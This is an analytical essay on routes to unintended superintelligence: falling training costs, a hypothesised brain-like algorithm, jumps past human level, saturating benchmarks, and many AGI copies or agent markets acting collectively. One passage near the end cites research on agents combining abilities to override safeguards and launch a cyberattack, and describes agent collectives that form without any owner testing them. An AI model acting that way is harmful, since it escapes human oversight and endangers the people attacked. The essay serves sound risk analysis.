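These times apply to a developer that has just enough computing power to train an AGI and never adds more. A developer with a fixed budget in dollars would be quicker, because it could also buy better chips. With yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware and threefold from methods, it would close the thousandfold gap in 4.6 years.

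If progress continues at these rates, even a vast gap in resources would not delay superintelligence for long. A million-fold gap would take only twice as long to close as a thousand-fold one. For resource needs alone to keep superintelligence out of reach for a generation, the gap would have to be extraordinarily large or those needs would have to fall much more slowly.

Researchers measured these rates on capabilities that somebody had already reached, so applying them to superintelligence, which nobody has reached, requires a large assumption. This matters most for Scher's estimate, which concerns catch-up, or how quickly a later developer can match a result with less compute. Later developers often have help from the model they are trying to match. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities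 with 3% of the training compute. The first superintelligence would have no earlier one to learn from, so a rate of 16-fold or 60-fold is probably too fast for it. Such a rate might be about right for the second, in which case a single careful project could struggle to keep the technology to itself.

The stitched benchmarks provide the closest thing to an estimate for new capabilities. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) at constant training compute. If that is right, freezing compute would have slowed progress by about half. But they assume that an improvement in methods is worth the same at every scale, and they had too little data to test that.

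A developer with a fixed budget also has to learn about the improvements to benefit from them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company might keep its innovations secret, or develop ones that work only with its own models and hardware. Smaller developers would then see costs fall more slowly, though they would still catch up in the long run if some progress kept spreading. But secrecy does not slow the company that made the discovery, which probably already has the most computing power.

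### Gains that appear only at scale

Some algorithmic improvements save little compute on a small training run but a great deal on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that most of the measured progress since 2012 is of this kind. Its experiments, which trained small models with and without well-known improvements, accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Adding improvements from other studies brought the total at small scale to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and his co-authors had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

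The main exception was the transformer, a neural network design that replaced the older LSTM from 2017. Its advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 8 times the LSTM's efficiency at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one. The other exception was the Chinchilla recipe for balancing model size against data. Extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

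Some apparent progress in methods may have come from buying more computers. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. If developers had switched to the transformer and then invented nothing else, that growing advantage would still have looked like steady algorithmic progress as they trained larger models.

This could make a fixed budget much less useful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that, for a training run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, rather than every 7 months. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take almost 11 years to close. Most of the efficiency gain came from the switch to the transformer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. That is about 9% a year,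 at which rate the same gap would take almost 80 years to close.

One real example lies between the extremes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. The training cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes attributes about sixfold to cheaper hardware, which leaves about a hundredfold from everything else, or a little under twofold a year. He guesses that better data contributed more than better learning algorithms did.

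There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the slowest figures. The experiments behind them used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's piece objects that the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out training after the first phase, which has produced some of the largest recent gains. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that this later training is surely an efficiency gain, because a small model that has it can match a much larger one that doesn't. Capabilities also kept improving during a year when, according to Epoch AI, training compute grew little.

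Developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they had a lot of computing power to work with. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit on computing, researchers might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. The past rate of progress at small scale would then be a poor guide to what a determined effort could achieve.

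A company able to train an AGI would also be working at large scale. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the innovations that helped most work best at scale, so they are less useful to someone with a few chips than to a company with hundreds of thousands. Forethought adds that larger runs might make new groups of improvements worth finding, and a company that stopped buying chips would still have those to explore.

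An estimate that the resources a large developer needs fall two- to sixfold each year fits the evidence better than either extreme, though confidence in it should be low. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would last roughly four to ten years, and perhaps considerably less if AI systems took over the search for better methods. This decline undermines the premise that anyone who spends enough to build a superintelligence does so deliberately and in view of others, because after enough years the necessary spending would be ordinary. A legal limit on computing has the same weakness unless governments lower it over time. Superintelligence could still need many times the resources of AGI, because better methods could reduce both requirements by the same factor.

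### A new method on little hardware

Gradual progress would give the world a few years to notice that the resources needed were falling. Byrnes, who set out the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario and considers something like it likely, expects less warning. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, and that someone will eventually find a different method that reaches it with very little computing power.

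He cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. The cortex, its folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar structure, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out more or less random. A genome of about 25,000 genes has to specify the brain's design along with the rest of the body. With that one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have many theories of how the cortex works, but none has produced a simulation that can do what it does, so Byrnes concludes that an important kind of learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

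He guesses that an AGI of this kind could think at human speed on about one gaming graphics card, and could even train on one, with a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100 chips running at half their peak speed would finish in under seven weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

Byrnes also expects a very short step from the first impressive system to a superintelligent one, perhaps no more than 30 person-years of research. He too thinks that imitation keeps language models close to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and the same process that took it to human level would take it further with more training. It could then have more artificial neurons than a brain, run faster and copy itself. He thinks the method might go from seemingly irrelevant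 to superintelligent in two years or less, while its developers were still testing what it could do, so they could easily create a superintelligence without having decided to.

Such a powerful method could exist even though nobody has found it yet, because simple ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but wheels on suitcases did. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, had no accepted proof long before a million-dollar prize was offered for one, and still has none, though a proof might turn out to be short. These examples don't show that the method is close, and Byrnes says it will probably take 5 to 25 years.

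Other participants in the discussion disagreed about whether even that was too soon. One thought that if language models stalled, there would be no compelling reason to expect a much better method within a decade, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found one. Another replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford the experiments. By his rough estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, which cost about $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later. Those prices make it cheap to try many ideas at the right scale, but they are not evidence that any of the ideas will work.

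A harder objection for Byrnes, which he links to a comment by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that a new method would work badly at first. Developers might need thousands of person-years to find the improvements that made it efficient, and the world would see capable but flawed systems long before a superintelligent one. Byrnes responds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* by looking at the history of language models. He estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved no more than about tenfold since the transformer, and that developers therefore got close to the method's limit soon after finding it. Much of the remaining progress came from better data or from adapting to larger computers, and he expects a brain-like system to need neither.

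Byrnes admits that the analogy is not strong evidence. One weakness is that his tenfold figure leaves out longer context, human feedback and training on reasoning, which made language models far more useful after the transformer, because he cannot express these gains as efficiency. A brain-like method might also have gaps that take years to fill. Byrnes says he cannot see what the slow step would be, but people usually discover such steps when they reach them.

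Critics also questioned the lesson he draws from the brain. Researchers have designed several rivals to the transformer that roughly match it but don't do much better. One reader took this as a sign that most gains come from scale rather than design, while another answered that the rivals might all share the same limitation. Later evidence also challenges the ceiling Byrnes set for language models. Genewein and colleagues describe AI runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which a system limited to existing human knowledge could not have done. Mathematics may be a special case, but the result makes it less likely that superintelligence requires a new method.

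If Byrnes is right, the premise that no cheap route exists is false. So is the premise that superintelligence needs many times the resources of AGI, since he thinks only a little research and training separate the two. His hardware estimate may be far too low. One critic noted that a brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing each as a single byte would take 100 terabytes, far more than a gaming card can hold. But about 1,250 H100s have that much memory, and at $30,000 each they would cost less than $40 million. Training would take more, but the total could still be small compared with the $13 billion of chips in the 91-fold example. Even if Byrnes has underestimated the hardware by a factor of a thousand, a method like the one he describes would still put superintelligence within the budget of a medium-sized company.

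## Whether one training run could pass human level unintentionally

If the resources needed to train a superintelligence keep falling, a company could one day train one on a budget it considered normal. It could then overshoot human level in a single training run if that run produced a large jump in ability. It could also cross into superintelligence unnoticed through a series of modest upgrades if it measured the systems' abilities poorly.

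### The argument that human level is easy to overshoot

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein near the low end of a scale of intelligence, with the last two almost touching. He argued that the idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ by a few minor genetic changes at most, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. If the human range is that narrow, a quickly improving AI will not spend long in it, and one upgrade might take a system from below the range to above it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, thought Einstein belonged much higher on the scale.

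The writer Scott Alexander illustrated the idea in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) with an invented scale of intelligence on which computers gain two points a year. They would take 70 years to get from a village idiot to Einstein if the two scored 60 and 200, but only five if they scored 90 and 100. Alexander thought the narrower gap fitted evolution better. By his account, it took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, while getting from an average person to Einstein took no further evolution, only random variation.

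These comparisons measure the distance between brain designs, but an overshoot depends on how much work AI developers have to do. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* treats these as separate issues, and a small distance between designs doesn't imply little work for developers. Random variation can produce an Einstein because it starts with a working human brain, whereas developers start with something that may be much harder to improve. Better evidence comes from skills for which we know roughly when AI entered and then exceeded the human range.

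### How long AI took to cross the human range

Computers took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A 1957 program played at about 800 on the Elo rating scale, which is beginner level. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, just above the highest rating any human has achieved. The average gain was 43 points a year. At that rate, going from the level of an ordinary professional (about 2200) to that of the best human ever would take 16 years. Programs improved only slightly faster after leaving the human range, gaining about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020. The 1957 rating comes from a book that gives no source for it, but no plausible correction would shorten the crossing from decades to months.

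Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human ability. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. Alexander had used Go as an example of fast progress. In September 2015, no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

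Both accounts of Go are correct, but the final six months matter more than the thirty years before them for judging whether a training run could pass human level by accident. DeepMind applied a new method and far more computing power to a game that mostly small teams had worked on, and its program crossed the whole range of professional skill almost at once. Decades of gradual progress therefore don't guarantee that the next step will be gradual.

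Other skills fall in between. AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, but only three to go from untrained to trained human accuracy at classifying images. "The human range" is defined differently in each case, and it is much wider if it includes people who have barely practised.

General ability also seems to be taking years to cross the human range. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that he underestimated how long AI would need to get from the village idiot to Einstein, and suggested that it arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1. As he also pointed out, a few years is still a small part of AI's 75-year history. But if the crossing takes several years and dozens of model releases, a single training run doesn't make it by surprise.

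### Why a test score can jump when ability doesn't

AI has crossed the human range much faster on some recent tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025. People solved about 60% of them on average, while the best AI systems at the time scored in the low single digits. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026.

Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September under the same conditions. Someone who looked only at this test might conclude that AI would go from near-total failure to superhuman performance within a year.

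But test scores do not rise in proportion to ability. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each test. A small gain in ability raises the score a lot where the curve is steep, while even a large gain barely changes it near 0% or 100%. On a standard logistic curve, ability is proportional to ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. This converts the three ARC-AGI-3 scores to −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The first rise is 4.5 units in about four months and the second is 1.4 units in about six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both cases. Three scores can't establish a trend, but steady progress would produce these scores, including the doubling in six weeks.

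A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), supports this reading. It combines many tests into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In March 2026 the best score was 158.6. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That gain of about 7 points in six months almost exactly matches the trend. AI therefore covered most of the range on ARC-AGI-3 during a half-year in which AI in general improved at its usual rate.

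Test designers also look for things that AI does badly, and developers then work on those things, so scores on a new test often improve unusually fast. AI won't have general ability until it has the skills that develop last. If AI crossed the human range in six months on every skill, but the crossings began at different times over ten years, it would still take about ten years to go from the first superhuman skill to superhuman performance at everything. Fast crossings on single tests are therefore compatible with a slow crossing overall, though they do show that the last missing skill could arrive quickly.

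### Predictable errors and unpredictable abilities

Scaling laws let developers forecast a model's average error before they train it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Genewein and colleagues agree that such laws have predicted well over a limited range, but note that simple versions sometimes break down. Forecasting what a model will be able to do is harder, because most tasks require many things to go right at once.

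Suppose a task has twenty steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish the task about once in 1,250 attempts (0.7²⁰). At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. The error per step has fallen smoothly, but someone who checked only whether the model finished would see nothing for a long while and then a sudden new ability.

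*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects many examples of what it calls emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then scored well above chance. If abilities really appear this way, a developer could train a somewhat larger model and get an ability that no earlier model had shown any sign of.

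Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers mark the answers. When they marked GPT-3 models' answers to sums as simply right or wrong, the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but when they gave partial credit for getting most of the digits right, the same models improved smoothly with size.

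This is a good reply to the claim that something inside the model changes abruptly, but it is less reassuring about accidents. The all-or-nothing mark is often the one that matters, because a proof with one wrong step is invalid and a cyberattack that almost works still fails. Partial credit helps only if the developer is tracking the right task. OpenAI was also able to forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. But larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether they judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed that trend. Because companies can forecast the abilities they measure, a dangerous surprise would more likely involve an ability they aren't tracking.

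### Gains after training

Developers can improve a model after its training run ends by training it further on reasoning, connecting it to tools, letting it think for longer, or writing better software around it to manage its notes and plans. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same gain as each such addition. Most matched the gain from multiplying training compute by more than five, and some by more than twenty. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

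Epoch AI's published ECI scores contain several examples. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. Less than a month later, DeepSeek released R1, made by training V3 further in reasoning, and it scored 139.7. At the current pace, the best models take nearly six months to gain 6.6 points. Letting a model do more work on each answer brings smaller gains. The "Pro" versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.8 to 3.0 points higher than the standard versions OpenAI released on the same days.

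The surrounding software can matter even more on a single test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% without any retraining when the Foundation ran it with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory.

Faster hardware is another possible addition. Alexander's FAQ describes moving a human-level AI from the machine that ran AlphaGo to a supercomputer two hundred times as powerful. Even if its thoughts were no better, an AI that would have made one great discovery in five years might make one every nine days. A company could certainly get some of this speedup overnight, but not all of it, because today's models don't speed up in proportion to the number of chips.

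Improvements added after training could make a model superintelligent six months after a company honestly tested it and found that it fell short. An overshoot is therefore more likely than the size of a training run alone would suggest. The chance of an unnoticed crossing rises even more, because people add these improvements one at a time, and some of them are customers who never test the result.

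### Tests that run out

According to Epoch AI, AI tests tend to stop being useful within one to three years, as the best models approach the maximum score. A company that relies on an old test will see little change in its best models' scores even if the models are improving quickly.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid this by measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and that it had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

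But the reliability of a horizon measurement depends on the tasks used. In its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that the tasks in its original measure had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. In May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and warns that METR may skip some models. A model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 200-hour horizon could both complete nearly every task, so their results would look much the same. Testing for a one-month horizon requires devising tasks that take a skilled person a month and, preferably, paying people to do them for comparison.

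The ECI has no maximum, so it can keep rising as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests. But a score means nothing by itself, and no point on the scale marks AGI or superintelligence. Developers can also tune models to the tests. Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. This is a serious limitation if the danger comes from a few extraordinary skills, as MIRI's treaty definition allows.

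Measures can also differ on whether a new model is much better than the last. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, is 4 points ahead of it on the ECI. On the combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the two perform about equally, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Astra's hallucination rate on one knowledge test had fallen from 92% to 51%, and OpenAI reports that its score on a computer-use test rose from 65.7% to 72.6%. Astra leads in mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. If experts can't agree on how much better one model is than another when thousands of people use both, they may well disagree about whether an internal model has crossed a threshold that has no test.

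### How large one step has been

The ECI is still the best record of how much ability one new model adds, and most of the steps are small. Between March 2025 and June 2026, eleven successive models set new records, each beating the last by 0.3 to 3.2 points. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so even the largest step was worth less than three months of progress. Extending the trend to the start of 2027 gives a score of 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. A model at the top of that interval would be five to six months ahead of the trend, which would surprise people but would hardly be a leap to superintelligence.

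The exceptions came in late 2024, with OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. In September o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points, and in December o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0. Models without such training had been improving by 6 points a year, so each release added roughly a year's worth of progress, and progress since then has been more than twice as fast. The steadiness of the index is therefore good evidence about upgrades that use familiar methods, but weaker evidence about a new method. Progress in computer Go followed a similar pattern.

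Steps also look small partly because companies release models so often. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than the original GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra scored 16 more than GPT-5. A company that skipped all the models in between would see the whole increase in one step. It could reduce the risk by testing copies of the model saved partway through training, although these copies would lack the later gains.

A rough calculation suggests that the jump from AGI to ASI, as DeepMind defines it, would be larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Suppose an AGI can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. DeepMind's definition requires an ASI to match at least 100,000 person-years of work, or about 200 million hours. That is 1.25 million times as long, or about 20 doublings. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, each doubling of METR's time horizon corresponded to about 5 points,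 so 20 doublings would be about 100 points, or seven years of progress at the current rate. This extrapolates both measures far beyond anything researchers have tested, and a project shared among ten thousand people isn't really one long task. But the jump would still be larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 if the estimate were three times too high.

A developer using familiar methods would need to fit seven years of progress into one run to cover that distance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, so the run would need ten million times the effective compute of the AGI before it, which nobody would use by mistake. A new method could supply much of the gain without the extra hardware, but it would have to add about eight times as much as o1-mini and o1 did together. Byrnes expects a discovery of roughly that kind, and we can't rule it out from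 the record of language models.

Under a less demanding definition of superintelligence, one ordinary upgrade might be enough to reach it. An AGI that was already superhuman at most tasks but only typical at a few would match experts at every task once it improved at those few. Even DeepMind's bar could be reached gradually. A company that released a new model every two months and gained 2.3 points each time would cover the same 100 points in about 43 upgrades. Each upgrade would look routine, and no test in use today could identify the one that produced a superintelligence.

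## Whether many human-level systems together amount to a superintelligence

A superintelligence might also form without any single system becoming more capable than a person. Organisations of ordinary people build airliners, which none of their members could build alone. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would fall short of ASI.

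### How many copies one cluster can run

A company that has trained an AGI already owns the hardware to run many copies of it. Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. Training an AGI with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster that did this in 100 days would perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Running the AGI would take about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so the same cluster could produce about 7 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 690,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

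The number of parameters cancels out, because a bigger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. The number of copies depends only on how much text the model learned from, how long the training took and how fast each copy runs. Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible error takes twelve times as much text, so a developer that trained on that much text in the same 100 days could run twelve times as many copies of the better model. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar estimate from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thought that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel at 10 words a second, and that the number would grow tenfold with each generation.

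These figures assume that chips do as much useful arithmetic when running a model as when training one. Chips usually do less when running a model, partly because they have to wait for data from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that companies use only 5% to 30% of their chips' capacity when running models. If training used 50%, the 690,000 copies would shrink to between 69,000 and about 410,000. The calculation also leaves out the extra arithmetic needed for long documents and the memory needed for each copy's working notes.

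It also assumes that the company gives the whole cluster to these copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls a similar assumption about AI researchers irregular, and points out that cloud companies use most of their computing to serve customers. But AGIs that serve customers are still running copies. They would work for thousands of different people instead of one project, so they would be less useful to anyone trying to build a superintelligence, but they could still form one by accident.

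Epoch AI estimates that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A model generating 10 tokens a second roughly matches that speed. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so at 10 tokens a second it would need between 3 and 28 hours. Combining these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers on the tasks GPT-5 could do (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million), compared with 2.1 million staff at the world's largest employer.

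Companies have a good commercial reason to run this many copies, because they pay for training only once and every copy benefits from it. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a company that doubles its number of copies doubles its output. If it also doubles its training compute, its output quadruples, because each copy is better.

### Groups with and without a director

A group of AGIs could have a central director. Human organisations need many layers of management because people communicate slowly, and no chief executive can listen to 100,000 employees. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive might be able to talk to all of them. The employees might all be copies of one system and share its goals. Identical copies could also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that learning makes to their parameters. Such a group might be what philosophers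 call a group agent, with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members.

A directed group could still become superintelligent by accident. A company might assemble a huge automated workforce to write software and find that it could do much more. But the company would have decided to assemble it, would know what it cost, and could in principle switch it off.

A group that forms through a market has no such owner. In DeepMind's account, AGI agents trade services, and prices and auctions direct them to the work that pays best. Each agent responds only to its own incentives, yet the whole system may solve problems in ways that no participant understands, much as financial markets do. For example, a drug company's agent might hire another firm's agent to run simulations, and that agent might buy data from a third, while each owner sees a useful service at a fair price.

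A superintelligence made up of many human-level systems would be the clearest case of one that no developer set out to build and no training run produced. Nobody could test it before release, because the systems would never be released as a whole. The argument that superintelligence would be too expensive to build does not rule it out, since each owner would be paying only for their own systems, for other purposes.

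Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* classifies groups of agents by whether they have one or many leaders, take instructions from one or many users, and come from one or many AI companies. A market would have many leaders, users and companies. Pathways AI expects groups that mix several companies' agents to appear soon, and thinks their behaviour could be much more complex than anything seen so far.

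*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) also treats an accidental "super-agent" as an important safety problem. For example, agents that are harmless separately might combine their abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Coordination doesn't always need a plan. In July 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, hundreds of OpenAI agents formed teams and divided up their work unprompted. Coordination is harder in a market, however, because agents with rival owners also have to guard against fraud, settle disputes and decide what to keep secret.

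### What happened when researchers added agents

The market route assumes that agents achieve more together than separately, which is not always true. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked either alone or in a group of up to four agents. In some groups the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In others they reported to a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or had both a coordinator and discussion. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Single agents and groups had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so each agent in a group had only a share of that budget.

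The table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change from that rate, in percent, for two kinds of group.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change when agents worked separately | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
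| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all tasks and all four kinds of group. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news, another can read company filings, and a third can study operations, and then a coordinator combines their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. Groups assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting agent had anything useful to do, and they used much of their budget on messages.

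Groups also used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. They tended to perform worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain. That threshold gives little reason to expect groups of AGIs to fail, because a single AGI would almost always fail at the tasks that would make a group superintelligent, which leaves plenty to gain.

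Kim and colleagues' experiment measured what happens when a developer divides a fixed amount of computing among a few agents. A collective superintelligence would have hundreds of thousands of times as much computing as one AGI, and an experiment with four agents can't show what such a system would do. The researchers' statistical model also explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on data not used to fit it.

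When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled its groups from 10 to 20 agents, most models completed more tasks in total, but nearly all became less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%, apparently because agents could not handle all the requests in time.

Most models in these experiments had probably received little training in working together, but developers have since begun to provide it. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another. The business professor Ethan Mollick had expected that people would need to design organisations for AI agents, as managers do for employees. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he concedes that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too.

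In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Groups of that size can therefore do valuable work, but it is hard to know how much the number of agents mattered without comparing the result with what 100 agents, or one agent with the same total computing power, could do.

Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mostly solves problems faster, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He extrapolated the gains measured in experiments to a billion agents and got far less than forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume. He acknowledges that there is little data and that the returns might change. Extrapolating that far is risky in any case, particularly if the next generation of models is better at working together.

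### Why adding copies eventually stops helping

Some steps have to happen in order, however many workers are available. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If a fraction σ of a task consists of such steps and N workers share the rest equally, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (σ + (1 − σ) / N)

which can never exceed 1/σ. In an example from mempko's *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, 5% of a task has to happen in order, so no number of workers can make it more than 20 times faster. Twenty workers would already make it about 10 times faster. Going from 20 workers to 690,000 would only double the speed again.

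Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Asking a thousand people a question and taking the most common answer works well if their errors are unrelated, but a thousand copies that all misunderstand the question in the same way will agree on a wrong answer. If the errors of N answers have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as accurate as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to about ten independent answers, and so are a billion copies.

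*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes measuring this limit by fitting a two-parameter law to a small trial, then using the law to estimate how many members of a larger team would contribute independent evidence. The team has a hard ceiling when one parameter, β, is close to zero, but extra agents keep adding something when β is positive. Developers might raise the ceiling by mixing models of different designs. A market that included several companies' models would already have such a mix, so shared errors may limit it less than they limit a single company's workforce.

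Shared errors also matter less where a computer can check the answers. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a proof, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 690,000 copies fail is about 0.1%, and a proof checker can pick out any correct proof. Running more copies doesn't help if none of them could ever think of the key idea.

Communication becomes a problem as groups grow. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 10,000 agents form about 50 million, so they can't all consult one another. *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on software management, warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies the same concern to AI and suggests that groups grow more successfully if developers restrict who communicates with whom. In *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025), a single coordinator struggled as the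 researchers increased its team from three agents to nine. They got better results by adding coordinators in proportion to the number of agents, with a central model above them.

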